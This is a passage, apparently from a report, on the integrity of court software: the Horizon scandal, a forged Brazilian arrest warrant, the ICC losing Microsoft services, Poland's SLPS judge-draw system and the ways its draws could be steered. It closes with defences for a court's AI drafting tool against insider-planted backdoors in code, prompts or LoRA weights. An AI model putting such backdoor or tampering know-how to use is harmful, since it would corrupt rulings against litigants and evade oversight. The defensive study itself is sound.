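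In a civil case in 2007, the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ordered Castleton to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Seema Misra had a lawyer, an expert and some of the data at her trial in October 2010 for stealing about £75,000. The prosecutor argued that a system with so many users had to be "a pretty robust system", and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury did not hear about a bug in some 60 branches that the Post Office and Fujitsu were discussing that autumn. It convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

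The presumption was only part of the problem. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it mainly blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon and disclose what it knew. The judgment also described legal advice from 2013, in which a barrister recorded hearing that someone had ordered minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults to be shredded. Full disclosure would have given defendants the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. Without it, many pleaded guilty, often to false accounting, and no court examined the software in their cases.

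Until April 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed it because it was cumbersome and, in the Law Commission's view, did little to expose real errors. Keeping it might not have prevented Misra's conviction, since a Fujitsu employee would probably have given the court the necessary assurance. But it would at least have put a named person on record vouching for the system, and the defence could have questioned that person.

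### The presumption in 2026

The presumption is still law in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025 but did not follow up with a bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Her revised version in March was milder and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

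James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the minister had written to him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment on 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament, trusting the minister to act through court rules and guidance for prosecutors.

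Reform of those rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring someone to prove, in every case with computer output, that the computer worked. The objection is fair, since most prosecutions now involve phone records, camera footage or database entries. The committee approved draft changes on computer output and hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers. In June it made its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which take effect on 5 October, but it left the hearsay rules unchanged.

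The committee's drafts, even if adopted, will probably leave the presumption about computers in place. The drafts are meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one of which expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) also show the committee accepting that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, as is the presumption about computers.

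According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the March debate, the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A litigant in the small-claims court would have the same difficulty with a draft ruling. Misra's lawyer could cross-examine a Fujitsu engineer, but a party who loses because of an altered draft has no witness to question, since the software's output reaches them as the judge's own reasoning.

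### A false arrest warrant in Brazil

The National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, runs a national database of arrest warrants. On 4 January 2023, an intruder added a false warrant for Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, according to a decision the court issued that year (STF, 2023). Moraes appeared to have signed the warrant for his own arrest. The text, which Brasil de Fato reproduces, includes a request that he be given exemplary punishment and ends with a slogan used by President Lula's supporters.

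The intruder was Walter Delgatti, a hacker already known for obtaining the private messages of Brazilian prosecutors. He confessed and told investigators that he had logged in with legitimate users' credentials and that some of the council's passwords were very weak. The database therefore treated the warrant as if an authorised user had entered it. Police forensic staff found signs of manipulation in files and user accounts, according to Congresso em Foco's *PGR denuncia Carla Zambelli por tentativa de invasão ao sistema do CNJ*. The police also reported 11 false orders for the release of prisoners.

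The false warrant was easy to discover without an audit because its wording was absurd and it named one of the best-known people in Brazil. The press reported it within about a day. A warrant with ordinary wording, for an unknown person with a common name, might have stayed in the database until the police made an arrest. If a court had used AI to draft bail decisions, the tool would have treated such a warrant as genuine because it came from the official source.

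In May 2025 five Supreme Court justices unanimously convicted Delgatti and Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, of breaking into a computer system and making false statements in documents. Prosecutors accused Zambelli of commissioning the intrusion, but her lawyer denied that she had ever asked Delgatti to break into anything. MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025) reports sentences of eight years and three months for Delgatti and ten years for Zambelli, and joint damages of 2 million reais (about $357,000). Zambelli left Brazil, and O Popular's *Deputada Carla Zambelli é presa na Itália* reported her arrest in Italy that July, after the court had rejected her appeals.

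Moraes was both the target of the false warrant and the justice in charge of the case. His dual role casts little doubt on the intrusion, which Delgatti admitted and the forensic evidence supports, but it is a more serious objection to the finding about Zambelli, who contested her involvement.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

A supplier can also disrupt a court by withdrawing a service. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

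Many people took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied this in June, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The company also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. These statements are consistent with the report about Khan's account, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect it or whether the court had a real choice.

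In autumn 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the court had to reduce its dependencies and strengthen its technological autonomy. Microsoft replied that it valued the court as a customer and saw no obstacle to continuing its services. The court will still depend on a supplier with ties to a government. But anyone may run open-source programs, so if the German company withdrew, the court could maintain its copy itself or hire someone else to do so.

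The United States later extended the sanctions to judges. In August 2025 it sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts.

If a provider withdrew the model behind the small-claims system, about 4,000 drafts would go unwritten in the first week. Everyone would notice, so withdrawal is a poor way to influence a ruling secretly. But the threat of withdrawal could make a court hesitate before ruling against a government that can give the provider orders. A court with the model's weights on its own machines, as Brazil's STJ has arranged for some of its AI, could keep using the model for a while, though the machines would eventually need repairs and replacement chips.

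### Legitimate access and weak records

Fujitsu's engineers were entitled to work on the branch accounts, Delgatti logged in to the warrant database with the details of authorised users, and Microsoft ran the service that Khan lost access to. A system that checks only whether a user has permission would not have stopped any of them.

Records of what people with full access did were often weak, or held by someone with an interest in the outcome. Fujitsu kept the logs of its own staff's work, and the Post Office chose what to disclose while it was prosecuting. When the Labour peer Kevan Jones, Lord Beamish, began to investigate Capture, the branch software that preceded Horizon, the Post Office said it had no information on it. According to Parallel Parliament, he and other campaigners had to piece together the details from people who came forward. The Brazilian council, by contrast, was a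 victim and had good reason to help the police. The public knows about Khan's account mostly from press reports and statements by the company that ran it. A justice ministry that runs the software for assigning judges, as Poland's does, has the access and the records, and may have an interest in who hears a case.

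## Poland's judge-assignment software and the ministry that runs it

SLPS assigns cases to judges in Poland's ordinary courts by random draw under fixed rules. It does not learn from data, and a clerk with a source of random numbers could carry out its steps on paper. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* calls the system "AI-driven", but the ministry's published description of the program does not support that label.

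The system is relevant to judicial AI because the executive runs it. The justice ministry developed SLPS and operates it centrally, and the minister issues the regulation that sets the rules of the draw. When the system started in 2018, the minister was also Poland's prosecutor general, and so was in charge of the prosecution in criminal trials. Auditors, courts and members of parliament have since examined SLPS, so the public record of what its operator could do is unusually detailed.

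### One draw, step by step

The Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025) describes the algorithm rule by rule. The software, SLPS, holds drawing sessions on a schedule. In each division of each court, it sorts the waiting cases into categories and picks the next case within a category at random.

Suppose the next case is a commercial dispute, in a division where twelve judges hear such cases. The program first removes any judge if someone has switched on "exclude from the draw" next to their name, if the court has suspended their intake of new cases, if a conflict bars them from this case, or if they are on leave for more than three working days. Say that this removes three judges and leaves nine.

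The program then ranks the nine judges by workload, a running score of the cases each has drawn in that category, and puts the less loaded half into a pool. Half of nine rounds up to five, but a setting called MaxPoolSize normally caps the pool at four, so the other five judges cannot get this case.

The random numbers come from a hardware generator, a device that measures an unpredictable physical process. The program gives each judge in the pool a random number and sorts the judges by those numbers. It then generates one more number for the case, divides it by the size of the pool, and adds one to the remainder. With four judges and the number 27,183, the remainder is 3 and adding one gives 4, so the fourth judge in the order becomes the reporting judge, who leads the case.

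Finally, the program adds the cost of the case to that judge's workload:

cost = weight of the case × 252 / (252 − days absent) × 1 / allocation rate

The figure 252 is the number of working days in a year, and the allocation rate is the share of a normal caseload that the judge takes. For a judge who missed 42 days and takes half the normal share, a case of weight 1 adds 1 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 to the workload. A workload of 31 would rise to 33.4, which might well keep the judge out of the next pool. Judges who are often away or have other duties therefore draw fewer cases.

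Some judges are more likely to be drawn than others. A judge building up a new caseload can have three entries in the pool. If only two judges are eligible, the less loaded one gets between two and eight entries. The earlier version described in Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021) had no extra entries for new caseloads, and it entered the first of two judges twice. Ordinary updates therefore changed the odds between 2021 and 2025.

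### A launch without security tests

Work on SLPS began in August 2016. The team in charge produced a list of requirements and a one-page note on the system's main assumptions, then stopped meeting in April 2017. The system went live on 1 January 2018, and the minister formally approved the project ten months later. These details come from *Realizacja projektów informatycznych mających na celu usprawnienie wymiaru sprawiedliwości* (2021), a report by Poland's state auditor, NIK, whose checks ended in April 2020.

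In its first year the program often miscounted judges' workloads. For several weeks in spring 2018, a fault understated the workload of every case by 10 to 15 per cent. In October and November, if a court passed a case to a substitute judge, the program could count it as dozens of cases, or more than a hundred. It then skipped the substitute until the other judges had drawn as many. In February 2019 the ministry recalculated all the workloads centrally. This fixed only some of the errors and created new ones. That July it gave courts a spreadsheet to recalculate the figures by hand. When the audit ended, the ministry still did not know how many workloads were wrong.

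NIK blames these problems on poor preparation and does not suggest that they were deliberate. But a hundred phantom cases would be a very effective way to keep a particular judge off a trial, and in 2018 they would not have seemed unusual.

The ministry also ran SLPS for almost a year and a half before it had the results of a full security test, in July 2019. Outside programmers had helped build the system in 2017, and the ministry had no record of their work except the statements of the people who had ordered and accepted it. If one of the programmers had added something improper, an investigator would have had little evidence to work from.

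### The fight to see the algorithm

The ministry at first refused to release the algorithm. The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, spent four years in litigation to get it, as it recounts in *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). The Supreme Administrative Court held that a step-by-step description of how a case reaches a particular judge is public information. It reasoned that this procedure directly affects citizens and that a computer now carries it out "due solely to technological progress". The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams.

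Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the document for the foundation, concluded that a programmer could write a working version from it. He was still not satisfied. Even if the ministry published the source code, he wrote, people could reasonably worry that it had subtly modified the code that was actually running, that someone was repeating draws until the right name came up, or that the random numbers were not very random. He wanted the ministry to publish the inputs as well, and to take its random numbers from a public source such as the national lottery. (The section on proving which system produced a ruling explains how a draw that anyone can check would work.)

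The source code remains unpublished, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*. It is also hard to establish which version was running at a given time. According to the 2025 documentation, version 1.18 went live on 24 June 2025. But in a letter to parliament that November, deputy justice minister Dariusz Mazur (2025) wrote that version 1.17.1 had gone live on 29 July, five weeks later. A litigant whose case went into the draw in early July could not tell from these documents which rules had applied.

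### Where someone could steer a draw

The list of judges is the simplest target for tampering. Court staff enter each judge's exclusions, leave and allocation rate, and Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) found that the program had no safeguards against wrong entries. NIK also found that staff often misused the exclusion switch, but treated this as a training problem. Żankowski asked who controls the switch and under what rules.

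The best-documented allegation about the list concerns the Justice Fund, a state fund for crime victims. The fund's spending under the previous government led to prosecutions, and in February 2025 a claim spread that only one judge had taken part in the draw for one of these cases. The Warsaw Regional Court denied it within three days and published the report of the draw. In an earlier letter to parliament, Mazur (2025) suggested that people had seen a second report, which covered the draw of lay judges for the same case. This explanation is convincing, but the court added that its draw had left out judges who were excluded from the category or whose intake was suspended, so a sceptic would also want to know who entered those exclusions and when.

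Changing a workload is subtler than removing a judge, because the judge stays on the list but does not reach the pool. Staff can add or subtract cases through a window for one-off adjustments. NIK found that they commonly used it when the rules did not allow it, which distorted the figures. It reports no instance of anyone doing this to influence a case. Anyone who can see the workloads can predict who will be in the pool. Because SLPS allows draws on demand, a person could time a draw to improve the odds of the result they wanted without changing any data.

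The pool size is a setting in a configuration file. If an administrator changed it from four to one, the least loaded judge would get nearly every case, and the draw would hardly be random. This possibility follows from the ministry's documentation and is not an allegation that anyone has made the change.

Repeated draws have attracted more suspicion. The foundation mentions press reports that SLPS chose the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of one person. On its own, this is weak evidence, because if the same four judges are in the pool for three cases, one of them will get all three about once in sixteen times. Across a whole country's courts, that will happen regularly. The program can also legitimately send a case back for another draw, and Mazur's November letter lists a fault that sometimes did so by mistake, after a court had deactivated the category in which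 it had registered the case. The ministry says this was rare and hardly affected case assignment. Some repeated draws have therefore been accidental, but deliberate ones, like the altered code that Żankowski worries about, are still only suspected.

The crudest method that NIK describes requires no access to the computer. A clerk could draw judges for two cases of the same category and then swap the folders. This was possible where several divisions of a court handle the same kind of case, because such a case has a temporary number during the draw and gets its permanent number only afterwards, and nothing in the system linked the two. The only protection was good office practice, such as marking a folder by hand before the draw. NIK does not say that anyone swapped folders this way. It wanted the ministry to close the gap by connecting SLPS to the courts' office software. According to Mazur's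 letter, that work was still going on in November 2025.

Tampering in any of these ways would be riskier if people could easily see who had changed what. The ministry installed a module for this in September 2019, but blocked it because it produced errors and overloaded the system. The database still recorded every user's actions, but only the central administrator, in practice one specialist at the ministry, had access to it. A judge who suspected the ministry of interfering would therefore have had to ask the ministry to check, and the specialist would have had to write a special query to answer each question.

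### Public reports and the 2025 audit

Anyone can now look up the report of a draw by its case number, and since October 2024 the ministry has also published the reports in bulk. A full report shows the judges' workloads before the draw, so a reader can check that the pool contained the right people for those figures, but not that the figures were correct, that the number was random, or that nobody had discarded an earlier result. Mazur therefore went too far when he told parliament in March 2025 that any interested person could already verify a draw. The bulk data are more useful, since a researcher could look for judges who receive certain kinds of cases too often.

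The ministry also commissioned a new security audit in 2025. According to Mazur's November letter, it covers the source code, the configuration, the web application and the internal network, and was due to finish on 10 January 2026. This is much broader than anything the ministry did before the launch. But SLPS changes several times a year, and an audit of its code and settings describes only the version examined.

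The same letter lists nine faults found since December 2023, none of which the ministry considers critical. One let a user reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge through a certain sequence of steps. The contractor found it during testing, and the ministry knows of no court where it happened. Another fault, introduced by an update, affected real assignments. For about a month, the program wrongly left out absent judges when it divided up a colleague's cases. The ministry warned all courts within days and told them how to work around it. That is a clear improvement on 2018, when serious faults could last for weeks.

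### Żurek's reform

Until autumn 2025, SLPS drew all three judges when a case needed a panel. That September, justice minister Waldemar Żurek changed the regulation so that it draws only the reporting judge. The head of the division chooses the other two, under a procedure set by the court's president and reviewed by the court's college, an administrative body. Żurek argued that drawing whole panels had caused chaos because one judge could sit on several panels and have to run between hearings.

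He also made a more serious claim in a recording quoted in 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025). Citing unnamed IT specialists, he said that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. He said judges therefore called the system "ziobrolotek", a pun on the name of the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro and the Totolotek lottery.

NIK's account of the lone administrator offers some support for Żurek's claim, since someone with full control of the database could probably alter a workload or a result. However, NIK was describing who could retrieve the log, and it doesn't report that this person ever changed a draw. Żurek's claim is about what the official could do, and the quoted remarks contain no example of a rigged case. His reform would not remove the danger, because the ministry's software still picks the reporting judge, the most important draw. An official who could fix a draw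 before September 2025 could still fix that one.

Former ministry officials replied that the reform itself lets court presidents pick panels. The Hungarian think tank Alapjogokért Központ, another critic, uses similar language in *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), where a chapter title refers to the "liquidation" of random assignment. The objection has some force, because the two chosen judges can outvote the reporting judge and the justice minister appoints court presidents. How serious it is depends on each court's procedure. A fixed rota would give the head of a division little choice, while a rule that mentions only the division's needs would allow almost any panel.

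The dispute soon reached the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on joined applications, including one from the National Council of the Judiciary, on 12 November 2025. The heading of Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation* (2025) describes the matter as a departure from the draw set out in the statute. The ruling was unlikely to settle the argument because the tribunal's own standing is in dispute. XYZ's *Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal fails to meet the standards of an impartial court* reports that the EU's Court of Justice has found that the tribunal does not meet the requirements of an independent and impartial court.

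### Case C-159/25

The Court of Justice has also ruled on SLPS. The case began with two appeals about late payment before the Warsaw Regional Court. The court's college released the original judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS drew a replacement. The Warsaw court considered the release arbitrary and contrary to Polish law. In February 2025 it asked the Court of Justice whether a court with a judge chosen this way was still an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

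The question has six parts, printed in full in CJEU's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025). In one, the court objected that a member of the executive developed the generator and made its rules. In another, it said that SLPS chose the judge "without knowledge of the source code", and that nobody could verify the algorithm or find out how vulnerable it was to errors and manipulation. The court also complained that workloads were uneven, which it said delayed cases, and that judges had no remedy against assignment decisions. It also cited the EU AI Act, which the section on legal rules discusses.

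EU Law Radar points out that a fair draw can hide an unfair step before it. If the college removes a judge improperly and a machine then picks the successor, the result looks like chance. Someone who wants to remove a particular judge doesn't need to control the machine, as long as any likely replacement would suit them better.

In his opinion of 19 March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann saw the removal as the main problem. He said EU law forbids national rules that let a court's college take cases away from a judge without set criteria and without giving reasons, even if the judge agrees. He considered random assignment by computer acceptable if it has safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference. In his view, the judge needs no separate right to sue if the parties can challenge the assignment within the case or the court can review it on its own initiative. That condition matters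 in Poland, where a statute barred parties from relying on breaches of the random-assignment rules on appeal. The CJEU considered that bar in an earlier case, *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2024).

Spielmann did not directly answer the question about the secret code. Under his approach, secrecy matters only if it leaves the system without adequate safeguards, but he does not explain in his proposed answers how a litigant who cannot see the code would prove that the safeguards are inadequate.

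The Court of Justice ruled on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that a court still counts as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law when a computer has randomly reassigned cases to it after the first judge asked to be released from them, even if that judge cannot challenge the reassignment. The Court of Justice added that SLPS should operate on transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

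These requirements are sensible, but a duty to have transparent rules does not obviously require the ministry to publish source code or let an outsider compare the published code with the code that is running. Poland has published the rules of its draw since 2021, so the ministry can argue that they are already transparent, but Żankowski's doubts were about the program that actually runs.

The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply to the people who run the system. It clearly covers a hacker, or a clerk who uses a colleague's password, but the ministry's administrator has permission to be in the database, and the minister has the power to change the regulation. A court could reasonably hold that permission to maintain the system does not include permission to choose the judge, so an administrator who altered a draw would be acting without authority. But the court would need evidence of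 what the administrator had done, and when NIK finished its audit, only the administrator had access to the database that held that evidence.

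## Safeguards on how an update is made and approved

A court depends less on one administrator's honesty if a change takes effect only after several people have checked it. Suppose parliament caps the late fees that landlords may charge on leases signed after 1 March, and the small-claims system must apply the cap. The vendor edits 30 lines of the code that reads fees from leases, rewrites one sentence of the system prompt, and fine-tunes the model on examples of the new rule, which produces a small LoRA file of extra weights. An insider could hide a malicious change in the code, the prompt or the weights.

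### The written reason and the second reader

The developer first writes down what the update changes, why, and which rulings should come out differently. Here, only rulings on late fees under recent leases should change. Writing this takes perhaps an hour. If a tester later finds a different result in a dispute about a broken boiler, the tester knows that something is wrong. A dishonest developer can write a false reason, but it stays on record under the developer's name.

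A colleague then reads the change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines against tampering with software, requires this at its highest level for source code. Two trusted people must agree to every change, and they must review it again if the developer alters it during the review, so the developer can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in a harmful one. Requiring two people would also stop a lone employee from rewriting the system prompt, as someone did at xAI, if the prompt is in the repository with the code. Reading 30 lines takes perhaps half an hour, but a small court that maintains its own software may not employ a second person who can do it.

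The guidelines list several ways around the rule. One person may control two accounts and approve their own work. An administrator can switch the rule off, submit a change and switch it back on. If a team exempts documentation from review, a harmful program disguised as a help file may get through. Courts would be tempted to exempt prompts and search settings because staff edit them often. Honest reviewers also miss flaws. An older SLSA guide cites a researcher who deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, where two-person review caught most of the flaws but not all.

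Nobody can review the LoRA file by reading it, but the reviewer can read the training examples and the program that used them, and check who could add examples. This is feasible for a few thousand examples about late fees, but not for the text the supplier used to train the original model.

### Two builds that must match

The SolarWinds hackers attacked the next stage, the build. The main defence is a reproducible build, which lets anyone produce an identical program from the same source. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because the compiler may record the date or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Developers remove these differences by fixing the date, the order, and the exact version of the compiler and every library. The court's auditor can then build the program on its own machines and compare the program's hash with the vendor's. If a hidden program on the vendor's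 build server had altered the vendor's copy, the hashes would differ.

Making an old program reproducible can be laborious, though repeating the check takes little effort. Secrecy is often a bigger obstacle. SLSA notes that a vendor of closed software would have to either show its source to several outsiders, which many vendors would refuse to do, or pay for several independent teams of its own. A court has more bargaining power than most customers and could make an auditor's access to the source a condition of the contract.

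The check fails if the two builders are not independent. If both run the same build software, one flaw in it may let an attacker corrupt both. Matching hashes also show only that the program came from the given source. If that source includes a poisoned library, or a biased sentence that the reviewer missed, both builders will include it too.

Model weights are harder to reproduce. Two parties who train a model on the same data usually get different files, partly because of rounding. The auditor could probably recreate the small LoRA file exactly by using the same hardware, random numbers and order of additions. Retraining the original model would cost far too much, so the court has to accept the supplier's file and can only check that it stays the same.

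The build that goes forward must be the one the auditor checked. The court can verify this with in-toto, a framework for recording how software is made. The court signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys of the people allowed to carry out each one, and rules about the files going in and coming out. Whoever carries out a step leaves a signed record with the hashes of those files. According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, the verifying program then confirms that the layout has a valid signature and has not expired, that an authorised person signed each record, that no step is missing, and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. If someone swapped the package between the tests and the signature, this last check would fail. in-toto's *Specifications* gives the stable release as version 1.0.

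A compromised build server can sign a record of its own altered output, so the layout should require matching records from both builders. SLSA also grades build servers. At the first build level, the vendor only supplies a description of how it built the program, which is trivial to forge. At the second, a hosted build service signs the description, and at the third, that service must also keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building. SLSA (2025) added levels for source code in the current version, 1.2, and is still developing rules for outside libraries. A court could write these levels into a contract, but they assume the vendor is acting in good faith, and the guidelines have no solution for closed software from a malicious vendor.

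### Wheeler's answer to Thompson

Matching builds are little comfort if both parties use a compiler that contains Thompson's self-copying backdoor. David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect one. Suppose the makers of compiler A have published its source, and they built A with an earlier version whose source is also public. The auditor takes an unrelated compiler, T, and compiles twice:

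B = source of the earlier version, compiled by T

C = source of A, compiled by B

B will not be identical to the makers' copy of the earlier version, because T translates code in its own way. But if T translates correctly, B does what its source describes, so it should turn the source of A into the same program that a clean copy of the earlier version would produce. If C is identical to A, A contains nothing that is missing from its source. If A had Thompson's hidden alterations, C would lack them and would not match A. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

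The method assumes that T has no hidden code that affects this job. T can be slow, have other faults or contain malicious code that targets other programs. The auditor chooses or writes T after the attacker has acted, so the attacker would have to guess the choice or corrupt every candidate. The earlier version of A must also produce the same output every time it compiles the same source, and the hardware must be free of tampering. Wheeler thinks the idea could extend to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

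A compiler can pass the test and still be harmful. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-tracking code to other people's programs. The test would not typically detect this. The AI compilers that Chen and colleagues used to switch on backdoors in models would also pass, because nobody had altered those compilers. A single court would gain little by running the test itself, since a compiler's maintainers or a national security agency could run it once for everybody.

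### What a proof can cover

Unlike testing, which tries a program on only some inputs, formal verification proves that the program meets a specification (an exact statement of what it must do) for every input the specification covers. Verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs random inputs to make them crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. The proofs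 show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, which Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts at 180 million lines. The core of the Rocq proof checker then verified them, so nobody has to rely on Claude's reasoning. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and patched some of the libraries.

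A court would benefit from proofs like these for the libraries that open filings, since a malformed document is a common way to break into a server. The proofs concern the compiled program, so they would also have exposed a compiler error that made it crash. They would not rule out a backdoor that changed a result without crashing the program, because that would not violate the proven property. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running a single-threaded program under Linux, whereas most court servers use other chips.

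A court could ask its vendor for proofs closer to its own concerns, such as proof that every document in the court file reaches the model, or that the search filter removes a precedent only if the database marks it as overruled. The second proof would rule out an edit to the filter that also drops three valid precedents favouring tenants, but it would not protect against someone falsely marking those precedents as overruled.

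People still have to write the specification correctly. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of programs with formal specifications and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck. An insider who drafts the specification can leave a gap to exploit, so a second person should review it as carefully as the code.

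Nobody can write such a specification for the model's judgment. "The fee does not exceed the cap" is exact enough to prove, but "the draft gives the tenant's evidence proper weight" is a judgment on which good lawyers may disagree even when they agree on all the facts. A proof that the server does the model's arithmetic correctly would not rule out bias, because a biased model also produces its drafts by correct arithmetic.

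### Three signatures out of five

The release now consists of code, a prompt, settings and model files, each with a hash. Suppose five people hold signing keys, two at the court, one at the supplier and two at an independent auditor, and the court's servers install only releases signed by at least three of them. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given key in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of stealing at least three in a year would be about 0.1 per cent. The court could still issue updates if any two keys were lost. Collecting the signatures might take a day.

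Under a plain three-of-five rule, the court and the supplier can approve an update without the auditor, because the court holds two keys and the supplier holds one. The court can prevent this by requiring at least one signature from each body. But a supplier in a dispute over fees could then block every update, so the contract should let someone else take over its key.

Several signers can also fall for the same trick. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different transaction. Each signer in a court's procedure should therefore calculate the hash of the release on their own machine and compare it with the auditor's.

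The Update Framework (TUF) is a standard for distributing signed updates. Its designers assume that attackers will eventually compromise the server that distributes the files, according to API Evangelist's *The Update Framework (TUF)*. TUF therefore divides signing among four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* calls root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. The root role lists the valid keys, and the targets role lists the approved files and their hashes. The snapshot role records which versions belong together, and the timestamp role shows which snapshot is the latest.

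In the small-claims system, the three signers would approve the list of files. The snapshot would prevent someone from combining the new prompt with an old LoRA file. The court's server would refuse any list older than one it had already seen, so an insider could not quietly restore a version with a known flaw. The lists would also expire, so an insider could not withhold updates for long without being noticed. The specification is still in its first major version, and FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, tests one of its tools against version 1.0.36. These checks would not help if an administrator replaced the program on the court's server that performs them.

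Suppliers can sign model files in a similar way. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A large model often consists of dozens of files. The tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes, so a court can tell if a file has changed or disappeared. The signature also covers the LoRA file if it is in the folder when the supplier signs, and it covers any backdoor introduced in training.

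### When all the signers answer to one minister

Suppose a justice minister wants the AI's drafts to favour public landlords. The five key holders are a ministry engineer, two court presidents whom the minister appointed, a supplier that depends on ministry contracts and an auditor that the ministry hired. Keeping their keys on separate machines makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop the minister from ordering them all to sign. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the minister gives the order and all five obey, the chance of an improper release is at least 2 per cent, whether the court requires three signatures or five.

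A court should therefore choose key holders who depend on different bodies for their appointment, pay and tenure. They might include a judge elected by other judges, a lawyer chosen by the bar association and an official of the state audit office, which in Poland answers to parliament. The protection is still weak if one party controls both the ministry and parliament, or if the ministry can change the list of key holders.

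TUF makes it harder to change that list quietly because new root keys normally need signatures from enough of the old ones. FINOS notes that in its system, replacing the original root file changes the identity of the collection of updates, and users have to establish trust in it again. A government could still pass a law to replace the key holders, but it would have to do so in public.

### The public log and the trial on old cases

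The court then enters the release's hash, its written reason and its signatures in a tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration. Its servers refuse any release that is not in the log. Signers who do as they are told could still approve a bad update, but a tenants' group could see that the prompt had changed and ask why. A log would also show basic facts, such as which version of SLPS Poland's courts were using in July 2025. The log is of little use if nobody outside the court reads it. It costs very little, and although an entry about a security flaw could alert attackers, the court can publish the hash immediately and the details after it has installed the patch.

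Next, the court runs 1,000 old cases through both versions. These cases predate the cap on late fees, so lawyers also have to write some new ones and work out the correct results by hand. A server could probably produce the drafts overnight, and most of the cost is the lawyers' time. Outside late-fee disputes, rounding should again change about five results at most. The test would probably catch an accidental fault that affects many cases, such as a model that has learned to apply the cap to old leases too.

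A fixed set of cases is much worse at catching a backdoor. Suppose the update favours one landlord, who has 40 of the year's 200,000 cases. If the court drew its 1,000 test cases at random, the chance of including at least one of the landlord's would be

1 − (1 − 40/200,000)^1,000 ≈ 18 per cent

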